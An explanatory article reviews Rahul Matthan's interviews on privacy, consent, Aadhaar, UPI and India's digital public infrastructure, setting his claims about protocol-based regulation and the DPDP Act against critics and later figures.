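# Rahul Matthan's interviews on privacy, digital public infrastructure and AI

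## Rahul Matthan and his long interviews

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer and writer. He co-founded the law firm Trilegal in 2000, runs its technology, media and telecommunications practice from Bengaluru, and has advised the Indian government on data policy for about fifteen years. Readers outside the law know him mostly for two books. *Privacy 3.0* is a history of privacy that ends with India's disputes over it, and *The Third Way* is about regulating technology through the shared digital systems that people use.

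He has defended the ideas of both books in long podcast interviews, most of them from December 2023 to 2024, when *The Third Way* was new. He argues that asking people for consent is a poor way to protect their privacy, and that governments should build legal principles into the technical rules of shared systems. He also thinks that societies adapt to new technologies, including AI, usually after suffering some harm.

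Matthan studied at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru. Trilegal says he has advised telecom operators and internet and data service providers, the kinds of firms that data law regulates. According to *Rahul Matthan*, a speaker profile from the Indian Institute of Science, he has written a weekly column, Ex Machina, since 2016. In The Seen and the Unseen's *Rahul Matthan Seeks the Protocol*, the longest of the interviews, he told the host, Amit Varma, that he has to find 950 words of thoughtful content for the column every week, and that he keeps a large database of linked notes to draw on. This habit may explain why he answers so many questions with historical anecdotes.

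### The Indian systems he talks about

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which public bodies and private firms build services. Matthan gave his fullest description of it in *The Third Way*, an interview with three hosts from the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things. He said such a system is open, so nobody needs a private company's licence to connect to it. It is also modular, and he compared the parts to Lego blocks that builders can stack in different ways. The data stays close to where it was first collected, and "pipes" carry it elsewhere when a service needs it. A break-in should therefore expose only one store of data.

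The term became common during India's 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Rai (2023) reported in *The G20 and India's Digital Public Infrastructure* that the members recognised the need for such infrastructure and gave India the job of building and maintaining a repository of it, to which countries contribute voluntarily.

India Stack is the set of Indian DPI systems for identity, payments, document storage and data sharing that work together. Matthan told Law and Other Things that DigiLocker, the document store, had about 250 million users and nearly 7 billion documents. His favourite example of the whole set in use is from the Covid pandemic, when the government needed to send money to a great many people at once. He says officials combined existing systems and had a working scheme in perhaps two weeks. Amitabh Kant, who led India's G20 negotiations, said 160 million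 people received a total of 4.5 billion dollars, according to News On AIR's *Report of India's G20 Task Force on Digital Public Infrastructure released* (2024).

Aadhaar is the identity layer. A resident gives fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) and receives a twelve-digit number. A bank or government office can then send UIDAI the number with a fresh fingerprint or a one-time code, and UIDAI's computers confirm whether the two match. If the resident agrees, a second service also sends the name, address and photograph, so a bank can open an account without paper proofs. Matthan dates the project to 2008 or 2009 and credits this second service with bringing banking to people banks had found too costly to enrol. UIDAI has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers, according to Identity Week's *Aadhaar Vision 2032 framework will encapsulate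 Aadhaar's evolution through the next decade*.

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets any participating app move money between bank accounts. A customer scans a shopkeeper's code and approves an amount; UPI carries the instruction to both banks, and the money arrives within seconds. The two people can use different apps and banks because every app follows the same protocol, the technical rules for exchanging messages with other programs on a network. Matthan put the traffic at about 12 billion transactions a month in 2024. He thought the official target of a billion a day was quite achievable, though it had once seemed ludicrous to him.

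The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit company, runs UPI. It operates the switch and sets the terms on which banks and apps may join, so its governance matters. NPCI has also been connecting UPI to payment systems abroad. In a chapter of TCS's *Reimagining Public Service Delivery*, NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, offers those links as a model for cooperation among developing countries.

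### A participant in what he defends

Matthan's government work began in Aadhaar's early days, when he joined an effort to write a privacy law for India, which Trilegal still lists among his policy work. Parliament did not pass such a law until the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act). In between, he sat on a Reserve Bank committee on household finance and on a government committee on non-personal data, chaired by the technology executive Kris Gopalakrishnan. During India's G20 presidency he was DPI adviser to the Ministry of Finance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile *Rahul Matthan* confirms all three posts, and Carnegie Endowment's *Rahul Matthan* confirms the last.

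Matthan was later appointed to two committees on AI. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, made him one of eight members of its committee on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, or FREE-AI. Under the terms of reference in the bank's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024), the committee was to measure how far financial firms had adopted AI, identify the risks and recommend rules for handling them. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, the IT ministry formed a committee in July 2025 to draft national guidelines on AI. The bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), which accompanied the finished guidelines on 5 November, lists Matthan among the eleven drafters. Three of his colleagues from the Reserve Bank's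 committee also served on this one, so half of the bank's committee helped write the national guidelines.

The appointment most relevant to the interviews came on 31 October 2025, when UIDAI put Matthan on the expert committee for "Aadhaar Vision 2032", a plan for the next generation of the identity system. The eleven members listed in the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI initiates Technological and Strategic Review* (2025) are mostly engineers, company founders, professors and UIDAI's own officials, and Matthan is the only one from a law firm. He worked on early versions of India's privacy law, and part of the committee's task is to align Aadhaar's architecture with the version Parliament eventually passed, the DPDP Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Rahul Matthan*, the profile with the longest list of his posts, adds a committee on harmonising DigiLocker with Aadhaar, an advisory group on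 a new DPI for postal addresses, and several bodies on health, securities markets and emerging technology.

Matthan is open about this. He interviewed Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's chief architect, in *Platforms for Society* (2020), an episode of Ex Machina, a podcast that shares its name with his column. The episode notes include his statement that he had "been involved in the Aadhaar story in different ways." He also asked Varma about the charges that Aadhaar had shut people out of services and that a small group of technocrats had hijacked the agenda.

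Still, his position affects how far his testimony can be relied on. He is well placed to say what the designers of these systems intended and what officials argued about in the room, but he has no special knowledge of whether the systems work as intended for a pensioner whose fingerprint fails, and he has some reason to be generous. His favourite statistic is an example. Citing the Bank for International Settlements, he told Law and Other Things that India achieved in nine years a level of access to finance that would otherwise have taken 47. Kant made the same comparison at the launch of the G20 task force's report in July 2024, but he said 50 years and, in News On AIR's account, did not mention finance. Both versions rest on an estimate of how India would have developed without DPI, which nobody can observe. Hearing it from both an adviser and an official of the same government should not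 make anyone more confident in it.

Most of the interviews took place before the AI committees and the Aadhaar review existed, so his hosts could not have asked about those, though they could have asked about the G20 post and the privacy law.

### The conversations

Varma published his interview with Matthan on 18 December 2023 as episode 360 of The Seen and the Unseen. It runs for 311 minutes. Matthan mentions that the Supreme Court's judgment on Article 370, the constitutional provision on the status of Kashmir, had come out the day before, which dates the recording to 12 December. Much of the early conversation is about friendship, note-taking software and time management. The show notes give an idea of the rest. They include Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article on the right to privacy, the Puttaswamy case in which the Supreme Court recognised that right in India, Matthan's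 own paper *Beyond Consent*, and the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

Varma, the host, had objected to Aadhaar for years because the state was forcing it on people, and he says in his introduction that this objection stands. But he now thinks the design is "pretty damn good", and credits Matthan's book and the conversation with clearing up some of his misconceptions. His change of mind is better evidence of how persuasive Matthan is than of how well Aadhaar works, since he heard the case at length from one of its advocates.

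A month later Milan Vaishnav of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, opened the eleventh season of his podcast Grand Tamasha with a Matthan interview, *Governing India's Digital Revolution* (Vaishnav and Matthan, 2024). The episode is dated 23 January on its own page but 24 January in the notes to a later episode, *Identifying the New India* (Vaishnav and Bhatia, 2024), which is a useful companion. In it the journalist Rahul Bhatia, who spent six years reporting for a book subtitled *The Unmaking of a Democracy*, discusses Aadhaar and its precursors alongside the Hindu nationalist push for a new citizenship regime and the coercive power of the Indian state.

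Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, asked the hardest questions. She recorded her 96-minute interview on 22 January 2024 and released it on 8 February (Ideas of India, *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*, 2024). In the transcript (Mercatus Center, *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*), she disputes his framework from the first exchange, suggesting that the real issue in both his books is control and that privacy is only one part of it. She then tells him that his third way should be a fourth, since China has its own model. Matthan defends his count, then concedes that "maybe I'm overfitting just because I like three."

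Two of her other challenges concern power more than classification. She points out that anyone can build on India's shared systems once inside them, but somebody still decides who gets in, citing licensed banks and seats on NPCI's board. Matthan replies with an example of what the protocol lets an app do. Companies could sell the sound box, a device that reads out each incoming payment to a busy or illiterate shopkeeper, without asking a regulator. This is a good example of free innovation on top of UPI, but it doesn't address her point about the board. She also observes that institutions everywhere now demand Aadhaar, although the government cannot make it mandatory. Her own Indian bank wanted her to get a number even though she lives abroad.

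The Law and Other Things interview is gentler. Its hosts, Saranya Ravindran, Bharati Challa and Sohina Pawah, introduce Matthan as a "stalwart" and mostly invite him to explain. The episode is undated, but his figure for UPI and his remark that Europe's AI Act had come "very recently" suggest it was recorded in 2024. It is probably the best place for a newcomer to start, because he defines his terms. Rijesh Panicker and Bharath Reddy discussed the same book with him in *The Third Way*, an episode of All Things Policy, a podcast from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school.

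Rohin Dharmakumar interviewed Matthan for The Ken's *First Principles* in September 2025. The two-part conversation is mainly about building Trilegal, including why the founders didn't name the firm after themselves and how it shares profits so that it does not depend on a few star lawyers. AI comes up near the end, in a worry about how junior lawyers will learn their trade. In February 2026, Matthan moderated a session at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

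The transcripts of these interviews vary in quality. Mercatus Center's transcript labels every speaker and links to the works they mention, so it is the best starting point for anyone who wants Matthan's exact words, even though its introduction misprints NPCI as "NCPI". Speech-recognition software produced the available text of episode 360, which has no speaker labels, drops the ends of some sentences, and turns "moral compass" into "model compass". Varma, the host, also talks at length, so a reader who searches the text for an opinion on Aadhaar can easily attribute his view to Matthan.

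The hosts of Law and Other Things edited their conversation with Matthan for clarity, but the transcript has no speaker labels either. It also gives Beckn, the open protocol behind an Indian network for online commerce, as "Beckham". The hosts tend to call Matthan "sir", which helps readers tell who is speaking. Carnegie's page for the Grand Tamasha episode has the audio but no transcript.

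## Privacy, consent and Aadhaar

### Where privacy comes from

Matthan regards privacy as abnormal. He told Varma that an animal that keeps secrets endangers its herd, and that people lived in much the same way until they began to specialise. *Privacy 3.0* gives examples from small societies. The !Kung of the Kalahari built their huts so close together that they could hand utensils to neighbours without getting up. The Mehinaku of central Brazil watched each other constantly, which helped ensure that everyone kept to the same agreement.

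In Matthan's telling, people built the first walls for security. A house had only outer walls, and the whole family slept in one bed, with the animals on the floor. He says indoor privacy was a by-product of heating, because a fireplace in the middle of the house needed a wall around it, and that wall made two rooms. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and comes from the West. He doesn't think India lacked privacy, though, and says couples had their own spaces even in joint families.

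Matthan values privacy because keeping up appearances is tiring. People put on a face for guests, friends and even their spouses, and privacy lets them stop. He thinks creativity comes from the mental effort this saves. He also acknowledges that many people have very little privacy, including families in Dharavi, the Mumbai slum, and that those who campaign for it usually speak from a position of privilege. He would like more people to have that privilege.

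Technology then took some of this privacy away. Early cameras needed a stand and a sitter who kept still, but Kodak's portable camera let people photograph anyone in the street. The number of American newspapers rose from 100 to 900 between 1850 and 1890, according to the book, and many of their readers wanted gossip about high society. Matthan sees Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article as a reaction to these changes. He says Warren also had a personal motive because he was angry at how society treated his younger brother Ned, who was gay. The article defended a right to be left alone. Matthan stresses that this right has little to do with property, although most people, following John Locke, tend to think about rights in terms of property.

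The story about Ned is a guess about one man's motives. The broader pattern, in which a new device exposes people and prompts a legal reaction, is easier to accept. Matthan told Rajagopalan that some privacy laws are still knee-jerk reactions. His comparison of social media to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, is weaker. His book says the design drove many of them mad, but they had also lost their liberty, so their suffering doesn't show what being watched does by itself.

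India's constitution has no explicit right to privacy. Its drafters considered one but left it out because, Matthan says, many of them were civil servants who trusted the police and administrators not to abuse their powers. He calls that faith completely misplaced. An eight-judge bench of the Supreme Court later held that no such right existed. Smaller benches recognised one anyway over the next four decades, but they couldn't overrule a larger bench, so in 2017 the court assembled nine judges for the Puttaswamy case. They held that privacy was implicit in the right to life and liberty.

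Varma liked the result but asked whether the judges had done Parliament's job. Matthan answered that a constitution has to be a living document and that the court had only tidied up its own precedents. But he conceded that it is awkward to call a right implicit when the drafters had discussed and rejected it, and he thinks the judges might have reasoned differently had they known this.

### The privacy paradox

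The draft privacy law that Matthan worked on in 2011 and 2012 relied on consent. He says he changed his mind about consent around 2016, when Europe had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and it was already obvious that people clicked "I agree" without reading. At conferences he asks who has read the privacy policy of every app on their phone, and usually only one person raises a hand.

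Even people who read privacy terms diligently face what Matthan calls the privacy paradox, so laziness is only part of the problem. Consent is meaningful only if a person knows every fact that bears on the decision, including what a company might later combine the data with. Modern data services involve more of these facts than anyone can take in, so consent is uninformed whether a company discloses everything or leaves things out. People also have to repeat the process for every service they use, which he thinks makes the task almost impossible.

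As stated, Matthan's argument probably sets too high a standard for consent. Patients agree to surgery knowing less than the surgeon, and most people think that consent still counts because the patients were told the main risks. His best reply is the Cambridge Analytica case, in which a political consultancy exploited data from Facebook. Matthan loved a Facebook feature that gave users access to their friends' friends, because it helped him find people he had lost touch with. The feature also gave researchers a vast pool of people to analyse, which he says no user who agreed to it could have imagined. A short list of the main risks would therefore have left out the one that mattered. The case also raises a problem separate from information overload, because one user's permission exposed other people who had no part in the decision.

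*Beyond Consent*, Matthan's paper for the Takshashila Institution, proposes an accountability framework as a partial alternative to consent. A company would still need consent to collect data, but that consent would no longer excuse it if its use of the data caused harm. He argues that the company can see how others are using the data and quickly cut off their access, whereas users find out from the newspapers.

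Six weeks after explaining this to Varma, Matthan sounded less sure in his interview with Rajagopalan. He asked what the alternative to individual control might be, and observed that companies and government departments can't always be relied on to behave. "I don't know if there are clear solutions to all of them," he said of these problems, according to the Mercatus Center's transcript. He didn't mention the accountability framework in that answer. The two positions are compatible, since a rule about who is responsible still needs somebody to enforce it, but a listener who heard only the second interview would think he had no proposal.

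### Rajagopalan's case for control

Rajagopalan thinks people care less about secrecy than about deciding who has access. She told Matthan that Indian law draws the same boundary for everyone, so nobody can choose how far to be included. She separates three concerns. The first is reputation, which worried Warren and Brandeis and which a person can't recover once something private becomes public. The second is surveillance, which became the worry after the Second World War and which harms the person being watched even if nothing leaks. The third is control, which people lose when they happily give information to one party without realising that they have permanently lost control of it everywhere. She thinks each concern needs its own kind of regulation.

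Matthan called her point deep and profound but mostly resisted it. He said the three concerns are intertwined because companies carry out surveillance too, and he cited the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism". He worried more that ordinary people wouldn't know how to use finer control if they had it, and he brought up the paradox in making this point.

Her categories are more useful than Matthan allowed. His accountability rule holds companies responsible for harm, so it would work fairly well for a leak that costs somebody a job. It would work poorly for surveillance, because the person being watched may never find out and may be unable to show a loss. The paradox also bears on some choices much more than others, since people can decide they don't want a government identity number without understanding data flows.

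### Who can refuse Aadhaar

When Varma interviewed the digital rights activist Nikhil Pahwa in early 2018, neither man had an Aadhaar number. By December 2023 Varma had one. He told Matthan that he had held out until the government linked Aadhaar to the PAN, the number Indians use for tax, and that he still objects to the coercion. He also avoids DigiYatra, an automated airport entry system that connects to Aadhaar. On his last trip from Mumbai, the first five gates seemed to be for DigiYatra only, so he walked to the sixth. Matthan's book had persuaded him that the government wasn't tracking him through it, but tracking was never his only objection.

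Rajagopalan asked whether compulsion still mattered, given that even local bodies now demand Aadhaar numbers. Matthan said he almost always refuses to give his, less on principle than to test whether he really has to, and so far he has not had to. He said this might be because he is a lawyer with "a slightly scary reputation", and that he gives in when somebody is asking his mother for the number.

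His second piece of evidence was about storage. Hotels have to copy a guest's identity document, and many once accepted only Aadhaar. The law requires anyone who stores Aadhaar numbers to "vault" them, meaning keep them in a secured store, so a photograph on a receptionist's phone breaks the rule. UIDAI has been enforcing this more strictly, and at least one hotel has asked Matthan for any other document instead. This improves how businesses handle the number, but it has little to do with compulsion, except that it gives them a reason to stop asking for Aadhaar.

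Under the Puttaswamy judgment, a state intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate means, and some lawyers add safeguards against abuse as a fourth requirement. Matthan says that officials he works with now ask whether a plan passes this test, though some departments do so more than others. In the interview with Law and Other Things, he contrasted this with 2012, when he struggled to convince the government that it needed a privacy law at all. Critics had spent a decade accusing the government of secrecy, and some departments had responded by publishing citizens' personal details. Matthan is well placed to describe this change, but he also says the drafters of the constitution were wrong to trust well-meaning administrators, so readers should be careful about taking comfort from officials' good intentions now.

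Pahwa, who runs the technology news site MediaNama, argued against Aadhaar in The Seen and the Unseen's *Aadhaar* episode, while the Supreme Court was still hearing the challenge to the system. He had supported it at first because it would spare banks the cost of checking each customer's identity. He changed his mind around the time of demonetisation, the government's withdrawal of large banknotes in 2016, when he saw people being pushed into digital systems that he had taken up by choice. He also objected that after states made fingerprints a condition of welfare, old people and labourers in Rajasthan and Jharkhand were losing rations because their prints had worn down or the connection failed. An 80-year-old woman who used to send a neighbour with her ration card might now have to travel 20 kilometres, repeatedly, to have her fingerprint scanned. He said some people had died after losing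 their rations. He also cited news reports that some dealers told people a successful match had failed and kept their food.

He had other complaints about security. Government departments had posted spreadsheets of Aadhaar numbers and bank details online, and a reporter had bought access to the database for 500 rupees. Rajagopalan later said that the leaks hadn't come from UIDAI's own servers. Pahwa would answer that any unauthorised access is a breach, and his definition seems more useful to the person whose details are on sale. Under the law at the time, only UIDAI, not that person, could take the matter to court. Pahwa wanted Aadhaar to be voluntary and one of several accepted documents, with numbers that people could change or cancel. He also wanted UIDAI to destroy the fingerprints and iris scans.

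Later in 2018, the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and tax but struck down the rules that forced people to link it to bank accounts and phone numbers. The ruling removed one of Pahwa's main examples of coercion but did not change how ration shops used Aadhaar.

Matthan's refusals to use Aadhaar at hotels and banks do little to answer these criticisms, because the dispute is about benefits and tax. He told Rajagopalan that Aadhaar remains mandatory for benefits, to stop people claiming twice, and that the remaining holdouts get no exemption from the tax rules. A lawyer who can offer a hotel his passport is in a different position from a labourer who relies on benefits for rice. High enrolment doesn't settle the question of consent either. Matthan points out that Aadhaar covers almost the whole population and says it was like a lifesaver for people with no other identity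 document, but Pahwa would ask how many of those enrolled had wanted it, and the total doesn't show that.

Pahwa relied on news reports and individual cases, and he gave no figure for how often authentication fails or how many of those turned away eventually got their rations. Cases like his show that the harm is possible, and a welfare system should have a fallback for it, but they can't show whether Aadhaar excludes more people than the old system of ration cards and pilfering dealers did. Matthan gave no figure for this either.

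### The data protection law

Matthan was hopeful about the DPDP Act when he spoke to Law and Other Things, though the government hadn't yet published its detailed rules. He considers the Act close to the GDPR, with some exceptions. He also likes that it calls the person a "data principal", where Europeans say "data subject", and the organisation holding the data a "data fiduciary", which suggests that the organisation holds the data in trust and can lose it.

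Matthan was keenest on consent managers, registered intermediaries through which a person gives, reviews and withdraws consent to share data. He said that readers used to European law would misunderstand the term, because it comes from India's account aggregators, which carry a customer's financial records between institutions with the customer's permission. AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) also traces the idea to account aggregators. As Rijo (2026) explains in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, European consent tools work for the website that installs them, whereas an Indian consent manager owes its duties to the individual.

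It's a little odd for a critic of consent to welcome consent managers. A consent manager could help with the part of the paradox that comes from the number of requests, since a person could see and cancel permissions for many services in one place. It would not make any single permission easier to judge. Privacy Laws & Business' *India's Consent Manager Framework* describes the scheme as an attempt to correct the asymmetry of consent, and it may shift some power towards the individual. A Facebook user with a consent manager would still not have foreseen Cambridge Analytica, but could have withdrawn consent more easily afterwards.

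The government released draft rules in January 2025 and received 6,915 comments, according to the Press Information Bureau. It published the final version that November. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* lists three starting dates. The provisions creating the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, applied at once. Those on registering consent managers apply after a year, and most of the duties on firms apply after eighteen months. The Leaflet's *India's new Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* points out that this gives organisations time to adapt while safeguards for individuals take effect gradually.

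Registration for consent managers opened in November 2026. A company needs a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, and the Data Protection Board decides whether to admit it, as IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports. Under *DPDP Rules 2025* (2025), the Board can also suspend or cancel a registration to protect the people whose data is involved. But the Board has no chairperson or members yet. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, and the appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Even registered consent managers would have little to do until 13 May 2027, when the provisions that let people act through them take effect, as Rijo notes. Constitutional challenges to the framework are also pending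 before the Supreme Court, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva.

The accountability Matthan wanted depends on the same Board, since it will conduct the inquiries and impose the penalties. Those powers also begin in May 2027.

The Act gives the state easier terms for using personal data. Section 7 lists uses that don't need the ordinary form of consent, including providing subsidies, benefits, certificates and licences. Under Rule 5, officials must follow set standards when they use data to provide these, and the contents list in *DPDP Rules* shows that the same standards cover some processing exempted under section 17. Section 17 also lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the Act, on grounds that include security and public order. So a person who must use Aadhaar to collect a ration may also have little say over the data that goes with the number.

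Rajagopalan suggested to Matthan in January 2024 that India protects people better against companies than against the state. He replied that the opposite was true for the moment, because Puttaswamy bound the state while private firms had "a free pass". The Act's text supports her view, but its main duties on firms don't start until May 2027, which has so far supported his.

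## Regulation written into shared protocols

Matthan thinks some legal duties work better as software than as instructions to companies. A privacy law can forbid a company from looking somebody up, and a regulator can fine it afterwards, but a well-designed system can make the lookup impossible. He gave Varma the example of Aadhaar, whose designers left out a search function that would have returned a person's details for any Aadhaar number, even though officials would have found it useful.

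### American, European and Indian rules

He reaches this idea by comparing how different places govern the internet. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects website owners from liability for what visitors post. Matthan told Law and Other Things that the internet might never have grown without this protection, because hobbyists ran many of the early sites. But it also left companies to write the rules through their terms of service and product design, and some now do this for more than a billion people.

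Europe responded with regulation, first the GDPR and then the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and others. European regulators don't control the infrastructure, so they can only write rules and pursue the companies that break them.

In the Indian approach, Matthan's third way, the law sets out high-level principles and engineers build them into protocols that every company on the network has to follow. He calls the result an infrastructure "on which regulators can regulate and innovators can innovate". He doesn't want to abolish the other two approaches. Someone has to state the principles in law before engineers can code them, and he is content for companies to write some of the rules, but not all of them.

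Matthan admitted to Rajagopalan that India built its systems before it had a data protection law, and that for over a decade most of the protection came from the protocols. So engineers and officials chose the principles, and Parliament legislated later. India is the theory's main example, but it departs from the theory here, because the protocols are supposed to get their legitimacy from the law.

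Matthan doesn't claim the underlying idea as his own. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software governs what people can do online much as law does. One of Matthan's examples also shows that a provision in a protocol achieves very little if the institutions it depends on won't cooperate. The web's protocol reserves an error code for pages that require payment (he called it 403, but it is 402), which could have let readers pay a tiny sum per page and do without advertising. Hardly anyone used it for decades because, he says, the banks weren't interested.

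Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, also describes three models, the American, European and Chinese, in *Digital Empires* (2023), which Matthan came across after finishing his own book. When Rajagopalan objected that counting China's model would make India's the fourth, Matthan replied that the American and Chinese models share a mechanism. In both countries, private companies build the platforms, and the design of the platforms sets the rules. The difference is that the Chinese government has much more say over what Alibaba or WeChat does.

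Rajagopalan sorts countries by whether companies need permission to act. An American company can act first and ask for forgiveness later, while a European one has to get permission first. A Chinese company may not need permission, but it can't expect forgiveness. In India, anybody already on the shared systems can innovate freely, though the state decides who can join them.

Her scheme shows more clearly who holds power. Matthan's helps a designer choose between tools, but the tool he recommends would suit very different kinds of government. He accepted this when he told Varma that a state with other values could design its protocols to match them.

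### A payment of 200 rupees

Suppose a customer who banks with HDFC Bank buys vegetables for 200 rupees from a stallholder who banks with State Bank of India. She scans his code with Google Pay, enters the amount and approves it. The app sends an instruction through NPCI's switch in the format UPI requires. Her bank then reduces her balance by 200 rupees and his bank raises his by the same amount, so the total in the two accounts stays the same.

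Matthan likes this example because it shows what he calls unbundling. A payment, which people think of as money moving from one place to another, can be broken into two matching messages, one for a debit and one for a credit. The system only has to make sure that neither happens without the other. Previously, people wrote a cheque, deposited it and waited for a clearing agent to collect it with all the others. Simply digitising cheques would have kept most of those steps.

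The state prescribes the messages and leaves the rest to companies. For example, the payment app Paytm came up with the sound box, which only reads out the message that confirms a payment. It doesn't change the debit or the credit, so it didn't need a new rule.

Sometimes a company's idea becomes part of the shared system. Early users had to give each other a payment address, which was cumbersome, so the apps introduced QR codes. But Google Pay, PhonePe and WhatsApp each had their own, so a seller had to sign up for several. Bharat QR replaced them with a single standard that any app could read. Bharat QR is probably the best evidence for Matthan's approach, since no app had much reason to make its code work for its rivals. But he has no formula for when the state should step in, and told Law and Other Things that regulators have to work it out as they go.

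He also says UPI is more open than Pix, Brazil's equivalent. When he visited Brazil, he found that most people used Pix through their own bank's app, whereas a UPI app works with an account at any participating bank.

The switch now handles far more of these payments than the 12 billion a month Matthan cited. *The organisation of digital payments in India* (Cornelli, Frost and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at more than 15 billion for November 2024. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports 24.72 billion for November 2026, or about 824 million a day, which was 21% more than a year earlier. At the same rate, UPI would reach the official target of a billion a day around the end of 2027, so Matthan's optimism about the target looks justified.

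These are mostly small payments, averaging about 1,260 rupees in November. In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7% of payments by number but only 9.6% by value, according to Reserve Bank figures also reported by IANS. Cornelli and colleagues attribute UPI's growth partly to its open architecture and partly to its being free for users.

### Speed, and what code can't judge

Matthan's main complaint about European law is that it is slow. He told Varma that the GDPR took about four years to agree and two more to come into force, and that the EU had to rewrite its AI Act when generative AI appeared. He also thinks regulators have issued so much guidance on the GDPR that a law based on principles now prescribes very fine details. He told Rajagopalan that trying to rein in technology companies with law is "bringing a knife to a gunfight". A regulator who controls a protocol can change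 it once, and every app that wants to stay connected has to follow.

He gave Varma an example of this power. If PhonePe and Google Pay became too dominant, he said, NPCI could adjust the system so that no app carried more than a third of payments. He added that NPCI had raised the idea but had not acted on it.

NPCI announced a 30% limit in November 2020 but has kept postponing it. The deadline for apps already over the limit moved from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, and then to the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). On 30 November 2026, people familiar with the matter expected a third extension, though NPCI had not decided. PhonePe had 45.1% of payments that October and Google Pay had 31.9%.

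So a rule for a system that NPCI itself runs has already taken about as long as the GDPR did, and the two biggest apps still don't have to obey it. The rule looks technically simple, since an app that reached 30% would have to stop signing up new customers but could keep its existing ones. It is hard to enforce because it would inconvenience people and hurt large companies, and smaller apps lack the money to take on the extra customers. Similar problems cause much of the delay in ordinary regulation, and a protocol doesn't remove them.

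Code also can't exercise judgement. Matthan told Rajagopalan that protocols are binary, meaning that a program either can do something or can't. Nobody can break the rules and apologise later, because the other programs on the network won't respond to a forbidden request. He regards this as a strength, and it is one for a rule such as "every debit must match a credit". But privacy law often asks whether a use of data was fair or necessary, and a message format can't determine that. A payment also complies with the protocol when a swindler has talked a pensioner into approving it. Matthan proposes in *Beyond Consent* that companies should answer for the harm they cause, which would still require regulators and courts to exercise judgement.

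### Whether the state should have built it

Varma came to accept much of the design but still objected to how it was created. He called it a "mai-baap" system, after a Hindi phrase for a state that acts as mother and father to its people. He pointed to the early internet, when governments and official bodies backed a networking standard called X.25. It lost to TCP/IP, which he credited to academics and hobbyists working together voluntarily. He said someone might have built something better if the Indian state hadn't crowded others out.

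The history is more complicated than that, since the US Defense Department paid for the early work on TCP/IP and later required it on its own network. Matthan didn't dispute the history. He said he would much prefer the TCP/IP approach, but that a first version of such infrastructure needs some official push. He would like later versions to come from competing experts.

Varma also cited Suyash Rai of Carnegie, who had pointed out that 35% of Indians with bank accounts had never used them. Matthan answered that the balances in the new accounts were steadily growing, so people must be using them. Growing balances show that some accounts are in use, but the total can grow while many accounts stay empty, so Matthan's reply doesn't really address Rai's point.

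Matthan's favourite statistic about access to finance, that India took nine years instead of 47, probably comes from D'Silva, Filková and colleagues (2019), *The design of digital financial infrastructure*, which the Bank for International Settlements published with a notice that the views were not necessarily its own. A World Bank report for the G20 used the more cautious wording "up to 47 years", according to The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023). Bureaucrats India's *World Bank's big thumbs up to India's Digital Public Infrastructure* gives the time India took as six years. The six- and nine-year figures may count from different dates, but it's safer to treat 47 as an upper estimate than as a finding.

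Varma then asked what would happen if a government quietly changed the protocols to watch people. Matthan thinks this would be hard, because so many services depend on the foundations that removing one part would break the others. This is in tension with his argument that regulators can amend protocols quickly, though perhaps small changes are easy and deep ones are hard. The stacked design also seems to protect existing features better than it protects against new ones. A government that wanted to spy on people through Aadhaar would want to add a search function, which needn't break anything.

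### Who controls NPCI

Rajagopalan's objections were about NPCI. She told Matthan that its not-for-profit status, which admirers like to mention, worried her most. The industry's dominant banks control it, she said, and most of them belong to the state, which bails them out when they fail. These banks have little reason to welcome challengers, whether those use cryptocurrency or a rival card network. A company that doesn't seek profit is also under little pressure to innovate. She thinks UPI may be harder to challenge than Google or Meta because the state backs it.

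Matthan's first answer was that customers never see NPCI. They see Google Pay and PhonePe, and when one fails they immediately switch to the other, so both companies work hard to keep their apps running. Rajagopalan replied that this only moved the platform down a level, since the apps had become competitors on top of NPCI. Matthan asked whether that wasn't a good thing.

It is good for customers, but it does little to discipline NPCI. The app market is also rather concentrated. Matthan put the two leaders' share at close to 80% in January 2024. According to Business Standard, it was 85.1% that October and had fallen to 77% two years later, with Google Pay accounting for most of the loss. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says there is no barrier to entry and that 600 million people have yet to join UPI. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though smaller apps' recent gains lend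 his claim some support.

The Reserve Bank of India has considered licensing rivals to NPCI, and Matthan did not completely rule out the idea. But he said customers of one network would want to pay customers of another, so something would have to connect the networks, and whoever ran that connection would hold the power NPCI holds now. The alternatives he saw were unconnected networks, which would leave some shops unable to take some payments, or a decentralised system like a blockchain, which he doubted could handle so many payments.

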